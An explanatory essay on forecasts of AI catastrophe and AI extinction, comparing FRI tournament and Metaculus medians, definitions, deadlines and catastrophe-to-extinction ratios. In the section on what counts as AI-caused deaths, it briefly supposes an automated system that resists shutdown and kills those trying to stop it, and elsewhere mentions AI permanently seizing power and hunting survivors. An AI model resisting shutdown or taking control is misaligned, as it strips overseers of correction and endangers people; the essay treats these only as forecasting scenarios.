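# Forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI extinction: how the probabilities compare and what they imply about expected deaths

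## The two questions forecasters are asked

Forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI extinction are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by a given date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked AI specialists about both outcomes in a tournament on threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the specialists' median forecasts were a 12% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it causes human extinction by the same date.

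Comparing these two numbers helps show which outcome accounts for most of AI's expected deaths, meaning the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Extinction kills everyone, but the experts thought it considerably less likely than a disaster with survivors, so either could account for more. Expected deaths include only people who would die in the event, not the generations who would never be born. Anyone who gives those generations much weight has a reason to care most about extinction, even if it accounts for fewer of the expected deaths.

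The 12% and the 3% come from domain experts, here meaning AI specialists. The tournament also recruited superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run questions about politics and economics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. A median is the middle answer when a group's answers are ranked, so a single answer of 99% cannot raise it as much as it could raise an average.

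### Where the two lines fall

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by AI in which at least 10% of the people alive die within five years. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, the threshold is about 820 million deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3–6% of the world's population, was below the 10% threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) still uses this definition. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), its survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, states more explicitly that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period must die by the end of it.

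The five-year window excludes slow harms. The tournament's organisers left out climate change on experts' advice, because its effects would come too gradually to meet the threshold. Similarly, an AI technology that raised death rates a little every year for half a century could kill a billion people without meeting the definition of a catastrophe.

The tournament's extinction question was how likely AI is to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". A population of 5,000 would be one survivor for every 1.6 million people alive today. The difference between 5,000 survivors and none has a negligible effect on the death toll, though it might matter a great deal for whether humanity recovers. A disaster that left only 6,000 people alive would count as a catastrophe and not as extinction.

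Not all forecasting questions use the tournament's threshold for extinction. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) does use it. This question is on Metaculus, a website where users post and answer forecasting questions. But an older Metaculus question, which Hadshar lists beside the tournament's extinction forecasts, requires only that the population fall by more than 95%. A fall just large enough to qualify would leave some 400 million people alive.

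Both questions also need the same deadline. The experts gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. Dividing the second by the first gives 60%, but that isn't the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, because the extinction forecast covers 50 more years. Even with matching dates, the deadline can fall between a catastrophe and the extinction it causes. If a catastrophe struck in 2095 and the last survivors died out in 2110, only the catastrophe would count as happening by 2100. A separate Metaculus question covers roughly this delay, asking whether extinction would follow within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million.

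### What "caused by AI" covers

To answer either question, a forecaster must decide what counts as AI causing the deaths. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an FRI study that reused the tournament's extinction question, gives the test in a footnote. AI must be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths, which includes events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the year before.

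This test is broad and doesn't require an AI to turn on its makers. It includes catastrophes in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design and release a pathogen (misuse), an automated system wrecks the food supply through an unintended fault (accident), or an automated system resists shutdown and kills the people who try to shut it down (loss of control). It also includes a nuclear war that leaders start because an AI warning system misread sensor data. The arguments that Hadshar collects from the tournament's teams cover this whole range, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. One team worried about armed forces that adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it.

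Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a group designs a pathogen with AI's help, stores it, and releases it three years later. The deaths would not have happened without AI, but its involvement falls outside the one-year limit, so a strict judge might rule the case out. Or suppose two states use conventional weapons to fight a war over which of them will control advanced AI. The war is about AI, but it is hard to say that AI was substantially involved in the killing.

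Such cases will get harder to sort as AI spreads. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and treated the main non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right. The "but for" test gives the second group some support, because AI must make the difference and not just be present. If a war would have happened anyway, the software in the missiles did not cause it. Applying the test still requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Two careful people could disagree about that even after the event, and it is harder to judge 75 years ahead.

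Some questions are worded more narrowly. The 2026 survey question is about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which a literal reader could take to exclude the war that a false alarm sets off. Some Metaculus questions use the phrase "artificial intelligence failure-mode". A natural reading of that phrase excludes the terrorist's pathogen, because the system did what its user wanted.

This affects the comparison as well as each number alone. A forecaster might include misuse and AI-triggered wars in her estimate for catastrophe but only a rogue superintelligence in her estimate for extinction. Her two answers would then cover different causes, and extinction would look like a smaller part of catastrophe than she believes. The footnote's test is for extinction, so comparing the two answers assumes that forecasters applied the same test to catastrophe.

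### From two probabilities to one ratio

Nearly every AI extinction is also an AI catastrophe, since an event that kills almost everyone has killed a tenth of humanity along the way. The probability of extinction is therefore the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe, once it happens, ends in extinction. Call that chance q. Then

q = P(AI extinction) ÷ P(AI catastrophe)

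The catastrophe-to-extinction ratio is the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of extinction. For the 2022 experts, the ratio is 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and its inverse, q, is 3 ÷ 12 = 25%. Subtracting the 3% from the 12% leaves a 9% probability of non-extinction catastrophe. On these figures, non-extinction catastrophe is three times as likely as extinction, so it would account for more expected deaths than extinction only if it killed, on average, more than a third of humanity.

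The 25% comes from two separate medians, so it may not be any one expert's view. Thirty experts answered the first question and 29 answered the second, and the expert with the median forecast for catastrophe may not have had the median forecast for extinction.

An extinction would not also count as a catastrophe only if the decline were so slow that less than a tenth of the living died in every five-year period. That is almost impossible before 2100, which is about fifteen five-year periods away. If just under 10% of people died in each period and no children were born, a fifth of today's population, or about 1.7 billion people, would still be alive at the end. Falling to 5,000 at that pace would take roughly 680 years. So an extinction that took twenty or even fifty years would still include at least one five-year period bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

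That holds if the forecaster counts any five-year period, as the 2026 wording does. If the forecaster counts only the first five years of the disaster, an AI that killed 1% of humanity in that time and everyone else over the next thirty years would cause an extinction but not a catastrophe. The exception also becomes a real possibility when the deadline is many centuries away. But with the 2100 deadline and the explicit wording, anyone who rates extinction as more likely than catastrophe has made a mistake.

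### Existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Many of the most quoted figures on AI risk answer neither question. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) at 10% by 2120. He defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which, as Hadshar points out, is strictly broader than extinction in the tournament's sense. It also includes permanent rule by AI systems, even if billions of people lived out ordinary lifespans under it. This outcome, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future but nobody has to die, is usually called disempowerment.

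There could also be a catastrophe that is not existential. An AI-designed plague that killed half of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would be the deadliest event in history, but not an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. Since neither category contains the other, the ratio of their probabilities is not itself a probability. Dividing Ord's 10% by the tournament experts' 12% gives a "q" of 83%, while using the experts' own answer on extinction gives 25%.

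A tighter definition helps only partly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports a 2023 follow-up to the tournament, with 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. It defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that for at least a million years either world output stays under $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. This excludes most peaceful disempowerment, because an AI that seized power could run a growing economy and keep many people alive. It also excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers. The worried group gave a median probability of 20% to existential catastrophe by 2100, but 32% to the death of more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The sceptics gave 0.12% and 1%. In both groups, treating the first figure as the chance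 of mass death would considerably understate that chance.

Surveys of AI researchers combine extinction with other outcomes in a single question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. One version covered only outcomes caused by humans failing to control advanced AI. A researcher who thought extinction almost impossible but disempowerment without deaths fairly likely could answer 10% in good faith. The paper nevertheless presents these answers under a heading that mentions only extinction, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the survey's mean answer, 14.4%, as an extinction risk. The latter also cautions that public estimates of "doom", such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, variously mean existential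 catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, and often don't specify a date.

A merged figure still sets an upper limit on the probability of extinction. If a researcher answers 5% for extinction or disempowerment, their probability of extinction is at most 5%. It would be 2.5% if extinction made up half of that figure, and 0.5% if it made up a tenth. The survey's versions of the question do not separate the two outcomes, so the share has to be guessed, and choosing between these two guesses changes q by a factor of five.

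## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts' 12% and 3% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants gave probabilities of AI catastrophe and AI extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered matching questions about nuclear war and other threats. Their answers show how the catastrophe-to-extinction ratio changes with the deadline, and whether AI's ratio is unusual. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts don't reflect ChatGPT or anything since.

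### Who took part and what they did

The tournament had 169 participants, but accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the Forecasting Research Institute's article on the nuclear forecasts gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Institute's figures must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

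The 80 experts included about 30 specialists in AI and 13 in nuclear weapons. The organisers counted people as domain experts only on questions in their own field. Some experts responded to an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, from the research team of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. The team wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered them $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

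An open call like this attracts people who already take the subject seriously. The call appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI extinction is common. According to figures that readers quote in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' medians are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022. The selection probably raised the experts' probabilities, but its effect on the ratio between them is harder to determine.

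*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against its dangers, and describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined a group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate and revision. Finally, each merged group saw the other groups' forecasts and discussions, and its members could revise their answers again. The published medians come from this last stage. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

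Each team also wrote a rationale, a shared document summarising its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. They wanted to reward persuasion that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about 2024 and 2030, they promised to award prizes for accuracy once the answers were known. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

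Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would converge on good predictions. They didn't converge, which Karger and colleagues find puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less puzzling if they were looking to support what they already believed, on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades.

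Participants who commented on the institute's announcement also blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details, and working with about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could carry such complicated arguments and had wanted to set up calls. The format can't fully explain the lack of convergence, since the smaller 2023 follow-up involved far more intensive discussion and also produced little convergence. The final medians are best read as the separate opinions of two groups that had heard each other's arguments and mostly kept their own views.

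### How the ratio changes with the deadline

The table gives the median forecasts for AI, with the catastrophe-to-extinction ratio worked out for each date.

| Forecasters | Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Ratio | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
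| | AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Ratio | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The ratio falls in both groups as the deadline gets later. The superforecasters' medians imply that one in a hundred AI catastrophes by 2030 would end in extinction, rising to more than one in six by 2100. The experts' medians imply a rise from about one in 17 to one in four. Taken at face value, both groups expected an AI catastrophe late in the century to be much more lethal than an early one, which makes sense if AI keeps improving. An AI catastrophe in 2029 would probably involve systems not far beyond today's, perhaps used by a terrorist, whereas one in 2090 could involve systems able to kill the survivors.

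The 2100 forecasts include the years up to 2050, so subtracting the 2050 forecasts from them gives a rough forecast for the second half of the century. For that period, the superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe rises by 1.4 percentage points and their probability of extinction by 0.35 points, a ratio of 4. The experts' probabilities rise by 7 points and 1.9 points, a ratio of 3.7. The two groups therefore almost agree about how often an AI catastrophe in those years would end in extinction.

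On this point, the two groups disagree about the earlier decades. Between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' ratio is 24 and the experts' is 4.3. The experts seem to have thought that AI could become able to wipe out humanity before 2050, and the superforecasters mostly did not. This calculation treats each group's medians as one person's beliefs, which they may not be. It also counts an extinction in the period when it is completed, even if the catastrophe began in the previous period.

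The ratio may fall partly because a deadline as close as 2030 leaves little time for a catastrophe to end in extinction, and not only because AI becomes more dangerous. The superforecasters' ratio of 100 also depends on a median extinction forecast of one in a million. A median of one in 100,000 would have made the ratio 10, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between probabilities that small.

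The nuclear forecasts allow a rough check. The superforecasters' ratio for nuclear war also fell steeply, from 500 by 2030 to 183 by 2050 and 54 by 2100. They expected little growth in nuclear arsenals, with a median forecast of 12,700 warheads in 2024 and 13,500 in 2040, so more lethal weapons don't explain much of that ninefold fall. The AI ratio fell about eighteenfold over the same dates. If the delay before extinction and the awkwardness of tiny percentages affect both topics equally, they could explain a ninefold fall in the AI ratio too, leaving only a factor of two for AI itself getting more dangerous. The superforecasters' AI ratio for 2030 is therefore weak evidence that they thought early AI catastrophes especially survivable.

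### Where the two groups disagree

The experts' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 is 7.9 times the superforecasters'. This is because the experts thought a catastrophe 5.6 times as likely, and thought a catastrophe 1.4 times as likely to end in extinction (25% against 18%). Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Using the experts' medians instead of the superforecasters' raises expected deaths several times over, but changes extinction's share of those deaths much less.

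With a deadline of 2050, however, the experts' extinction forecast is 37 times the superforecasters'. The experts put the chance of catastrophe 6.8 times as high, and the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction 5.4 times as high. Anyone who mainly cares about the next few decades therefore can't assume that the two groups agree on how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

The same breakdown for nuclear war gives nearly the opposite result. The nuclear experts gave an 8% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.55% chance of nuclear extinction, while the superforecasters gave 4% and 0.074%. The extinction forecasts differ by a factor of 7.4, about as much as for AI, but only a factor of 2 comes from the chance of catastrophe. The other factor of 3.7 comes from the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed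 more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about whether nuclear war would happen. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

The dispute about whether humanity would survive an AI catastrophe does not depend on a single physical model, as the dispute about surviving nuclear war depends on models of nuclear winter. The AI forecasters had to judge whether very capable systems would exist, whether they would be hostile or careless, and whether people could stop them. The answers affect the probabilities of both catastrophe and extinction, which may be why the two groups' AI forecasts differ by similar factors on both.

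### AI compared with nuclear war and pathogens

The ratio of 5.6 is low compared with those for the other threats. The table shows the superforecasters' medians for 2100, which Hadshar lists together.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
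| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 1.8% | 0.012% | 150 |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 9 |

Non-anthropogenic causes are natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their median forecasts imply that 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear catastrophes and fewer than 1% of pandemics of the same scale.

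AI accounts for about 27% of the summed probability of catastrophe from the four named causes and about 81% of the summed probability of extinction. The 81% is probably too high, because the superforecasters' separate median forecast for extinction from any cause was 1%, more than twice the four causes' total of 0.47%. Some of the difference may come from threats that the tournament didn't name, and some may arise because medians need not add up. AI accounts for 38% of the 1% forecast for extinction from any cause, still well above its 24% share of the equivalent 9.05% forecast for catastrophe.

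The superforecasters' spending choices fit this ranking. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, superforecasters gave AI more than any other threat, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely. But they put nuclear risk first when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing yet. Hadshar attributes the difference to superforecasters seeing AI as underfunded at the margin, so these answers don't show how much weight they gave to extinction.

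For pathogens, the tournament also asked about a third threshold, the death of more than 1% of humanity within five years. Clancy reports that superforecasters gave a 4% chance of an engineered pathogen doing this by 2100. Their medians for an engineered pathogen killing more than 10%, and for one causing extinction, were 0.8% and 0.01%. The probability therefore falls by a factor of 5 between 1% and 10%, and by a factor of 80 between 10% and extinction. They thought the hardest part of causing extinction would be killing the people who survived a very bad pandemic. Forecasters similarly argued that a nuclear war would leave survivors, because it would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and nobody would aim missiles at isolated Pacific islands. The arguments about AI depend largely on whether it would pursue such survivors.

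The pathogen figures are less reliable than the AI ones. The tournament's funders worried that public discussion of engineered pandemics could help someone plan one, so the organisers left the 10% and extinction questions about pathogens out of the main event. They asked those questions only once, in a survey afterwards, without teams, debate or rationales. Hadshar also calculated the combined pathogen figures by adding the engineered and natural medians, because forecasters weren't asked for a combined figure.

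The categories also overlap. A plague that terrorists design with an AI model could count as both an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic. If superforecasters counted such cases only as pathogen risks, the remaining AI disasters would mostly be those in which AI systems themselves act against humanity, which are the most likely to leave no survivors. AI's ratio would then look low partly because the more survivable AI-assisted disasters were counted under pathogens. We can't tell from the published medians how often forecasters did this.

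In experts' forecasts for their own fields, the ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk is also higher for nuclear war than for AI, but the gap is smaller than in the superforecasters' forecasts. The nuclear experts' medians give a ratio of about 15, and the AI experts' medians give 4. Biology experts generally gave higher risks than superforecasters, but Williams reports one exception in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* For a natural pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%. A habit of giving lower answers to every question about catastrophe therefore does not fully explain the superforecasters' lower numbers elsewhere.

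### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A tournament can't reward the accuracy of a forecast about 2100 until then, and it can never reward a correct forecast of human extinction. Reciprocal scoring instead scores forecasts against other people's answers, so it doesn't need to wait for the outcome.

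Suppose a participant gives a 10% probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, and predicts that the superforecasters will answer 1% and the experts 5%. To score her, the organisers ignore her own 10% and compare her two predictions with each group's median answer. If the medians are 0.38% and 3%, both her predictions were too high, and a rival who predicted 0.5% and 3% gets a better score.

The method rewards careful study only indirectly. If a forecaster expects the others to study the question carefully and answer honestly, then studying it carefully herself should help her predict their final answers. But she can also do well by knowing what people in the group usually say, and she is then rewarded for predicting their opinion whether or not it is sound.

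Hadshar notes some evidence that people who score well at this also forecast short-range events more accurately, though nobody knows whether the same holds for long-range events. If it does, the top scorers' forecasts deserve extra weight. These are the medians for the best-scoring fifth of each group.

| Top-scoring fifth | Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (16) | AI catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
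| | AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| | Ratio | 10 | 230 | 21 |
| AI experts (5) | AI catastrophe | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| | AI extinction | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| | Ratio | 100 | 6 | 12.5 |

The top-scoring superforecasters gave AI catastrophe by 2100 only a slightly lower probability than superforecasters as a whole did (1.82% against 2.13%), but their probability of extinction was more than four times lower. The top-scoring experts' probabilities were four times lower than those of all AI experts for catastrophe and 12.5 times lower for extinction. Both top-scoring groups thus thought a catastrophe considerably more survivable, with medians implying that 5% of catastrophes (superforecasters) or 8% (experts) would end in extinction, compared with 18% for all superforecasters and 25% for all AI experts. Giving top scorers more weight therefore lowers the probabilities of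 catastrophe and extinction, and also the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction.

There are good reasons not to rely on this too heavily. With only five experts, one of them changing his mind could move the median a long way. The ratios are also erratic. For the top superforecasters, the ratio rises from 10 to 230 and then falls to 21 as the deadline gets later, which is very unlikely to reflect a considered view of how AI's lethality will develop.

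It is also uncertain what a high score measured. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may have known what their friends would say.

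Worried participants may also have lost points by assuming that others shared their worry. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts, though this isn't evidence that they were wrong about AI. But the top-scoring superforecasters' median for extinction was well below that of superforecasters as a whole, so many of them must have predicted their peers' forecasts well while disagreeing with them.

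The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that forecasters with better scores gave lower probabilities for every source of catastrophe and extinction, and that people who rated AI as more dangerous tended to rate nuclear weapons and pathogens as more dangerous too. The top scorers' low probabilities for AI may therefore come from a general belief that the world is resilient. That belief could be correct, but it would be a mistake to treat their probabilities as the product of special insight into AI.

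### Forecasts that assume AGI

The superforecasters gave lower risks partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive within the forecast period. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to forecast human extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the economy just as profoundly.

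On this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The starting figures are lower than the tournament's 0.38% and 3% because Hadshar includes only forecasters who answered the later survey. The experts' median rose by a smaller factor, as one would expect if more of them already thought AGI likely.

The survey question mentioned "human extinction" without repeating the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors or specifying that AI had to be the cause. A respondent who took it literally would have counted extinction from any cause, including nuclear war. If many did, the rise overstates how much AGI adds to the risk from AI. Hadshar reports conditional forecasts only for extinction, so they don't show whether assuming AGI changes the catastrophe-to-extinction ratio.

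In the same survey, the superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. Treating the medians as one person's beliefs makes it possible to split her 0.225% in two:

0.225% = (13% × 1%) + (87% × x)

The first term is 0.13%, so x, her probability of extinction if AGI does not arrive by 2070, is about 0.11%. More than half of her estimated risk by 2100 comes from the 13% of futures in which AGI arrives by 2070. The rest could come from AGI that arrives after 2070 or from less capable systems.

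The two groups' forecasts were closer when the deadline was a century later. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2200 and the experts gave 7%, just over twice as high. Without that assumption, and with a deadline of 2100, the experts' forecast was nearly nine times the superforecasters'. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the danger comes. Participants also gave forecasts that assumed "transformative AI" instead of AGI, which the organisers defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 15%. The superforecasters' answers stayed at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' fell to 3% and 5%.

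These conditional forecasts also give a rough idea of how the 2022 numbers might change if the same people now expected AGI sooner. They have some reason to, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on questions that have since resolved. If the superforecaster in the calculation raised her chance of AGI by 2070 from 13% to 50% and changed nothing else, her probability of extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to about 0.55%. If she were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, it would rise only to 1%, half of what the experts who answered the survey gave without that assumption.

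## Conditional forecasts on prediction platforms

The tournament had no question on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to end in extinction, so estimating that probability, q, requires dividing one median by another. On Metaculus, forecasters answer a similar question directly. In October 2018 a user called Tamay began posting the Ragnarök series, a set of questions about global disasters. Most are conditional, meaning that forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another has happened.

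### The three steps

The chain starts with a question about disasters of every kind. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks how likely a fall of that size is within any five-year period. This threshold is slightly stricter than the tournament's, because births continue during a disaster, so a tenth of humanity could die without the population falling by a tenth.

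The second step, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), is to forecast whether an AI "failure-mode" would be the cause if such a fall happened. The third step, added to the series a few months later (*Ragnarök Question Series*, 2019), is to forecast whether an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would reduce the population by 95% or more. In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, an essay about the series, Tamay allows 25 years for this larger fall.

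In August 2025 the community forecast, which is the median of users' answers, was 35% for the first step, 28% for the second and 22% for the third. Multiplying them gives:

35% × 28% = 9.8% (AI catastrophe by 2100)

9.8% × 22% = 2.2% (AI catastrophe that reduces the population by at least 95%)

The 9.8% on Metaculus is more than four times the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022. Nearly all of the difference comes from the estimated chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which superforecasters put at 9.05%, about a quarter of the Metaculus figure. Going by their medians, AI accounted for 24% of that risk, close to the 28% on Metaculus. Metaculus users therefore seem to expect more catastrophes of every kind, rather than being unusually worried about AI, though their forecasts came three years later.

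### How the third step has changed

The third question in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* stood at 68% in October 2024. By August 2025 it had fallen to a third of that level, and in autumn 2025 it was back up to 30%. This table gives the whole chain for all three periods.

| Date | Population falls by 10% | AI is the cause | AI catastrophe reaches 95% | Implied AI catastrophe | Implied 95% fall from AI |
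|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11% | 7.5% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 22% | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| Autumn 2025 | 33% | 27% | 30% | 8.9% | 2.7% |

The implied chance of an AI catastrophe barely changed between the first two dates, while the implied chance of a 95% fall dropped by more than two-thirds. Much of that drop came in the first half of 2025, when Metaculus's forecast for the third step fell from 57% (around December 2024) to 25% by the middle of the year. AI systems were becoming more capable over those months, which does not obviously make a catastrophe more survivable.

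A change in who was answering could explain the drop. The third question had 230 forecasters when its median was 57% and 309 when it was 30%. Suppose that none of the original 230 changed their minds, and that a third of them had always been at or below 30%. If all 79 newcomers also answered below 30%, the median would fall to 30%. That is an extreme case, but it shows that the median can fall this far without any forecaster changing their mind. The answers were already widely spread, with many near 10% and many near 90%, so the median of 57% didn't reflect a consensus.

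Even the lowest third-step forecast for AI was well above those for other named causes. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance in September 2026 that a biological catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95%, and a 5% chance in October 2024 that a nuclear catastrophe would. The tournament's superforecasters also put AI first.

### How much the 95% threshold explains

The tournament's medians imply a q of 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. The third step, at 57% to 68%, was roughly three times as high. Some of this gap must come from the threshold, because a fall to 400 million people counts for the Ragnarök series and falls far short of the tournament's 5,000. The two can be put on the same footing by multiplying the third step by r, the chance that a 95% fall goes on to become extinction:

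q = third step × r

If the third step is 57% to 68%, r would have to be between 26% and 32% to match the superforecasters' q, and between 37% and 44% to match the experts' q.

Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021) concerns almost exactly this number, for a fall below 400 million. Its community forecast has been 29%, with a middle range of 8% to 50%, and was 22% in October 2025. The threshold could therefore explain the whole gap with the superforecasters and most of the gap with the experts.

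Forecasts from nearer the time of the tournament fit even better. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022), Tamay's summary of the series, gives figures from June 2022, the month the tournament opened. These figures, which give more weight to forecasters with good track records, put AI catastrophe at 3.06% and a 95% fall in population from AI at 1.56%, so the third step was about 51%. With r between 22% and 29%, the 1.56% becomes a 0.34% to 0.45% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% falls within that range, but the values for r come from only 44 people, who were asked about a collapse from any cause. If an AI that had killed 95% of humanity would keep trying to kill the rest, r should be higher for AI.

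The agreement disappeared when the third step later fell to between 22% and 30%. With the same values for r, those figures imply a q of only 5% to 9%. In August 2025 the third step was slightly lower than the experts' q of 25%, although a 95% fall in population is much easier to reach than a population of 5,000. No one could consistently hold both views, but different people gave these answers, three years apart.

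Another way of calculating q from Metaculus gives a different answer. In October 2025, lbiii's question about AI reducing the population below 5,000 by 2100 stood at 2%. Dividing this by the table's 8.9% chance of an AI catastrophe gives a q of 22%, which is inside the tournament's range. The 2% forecast also implies that a 95% fall in population caused by AI would have about a 75% chance of continuing to below 5,000, whereas forecasters gave a 22% chance for collapses in general.

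The second route has the advantage of using the tournament's threshold and being specific to AI. But it divides an answer from 76 people by the product of answers from several hundred others, and the two sets of questions define AI's role differently, since a "failure-mode" may exclude deliberate misuse. Rounding alone could also put q anywhere from 17% to 28%, because a 2% forecast might have been anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. The Metaculus forecasts give some support to the tournament's q, but they don't show whether the true figure for Metaculus users is nearer 5% or 25%.

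### The conflict with the direct question

Metaculus also asks about extinction directly, without a chain of conditional questions. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause and has attracted many more forecasters than the Ragnarök series. For years, its forecast seemed too low to be compatible with those in the series.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Metaculus's forecasts as contradictory and gives this as one reason not to rely on the platform for extinction risk. The direct question gave a 0.3% chance of extinction, while the community forecasts in the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Giving more weight to forecasters with good track records reduced the second figure to 3.66%, which is still about twelve times the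 direct answer.

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that it is consistent to think a 95% fall in population is fairly likely and extinction is very unlikely, because humanity might recover from such a fall. It would leave about 400 million people, roughly as many as were alive in the late Middle Ages. If the population falls below 400 million by 2100 and extinction doesn't follow within 20 years, Metaculus forecasters give a 75% chance that it climbs back to 5 billion by the year 3000.

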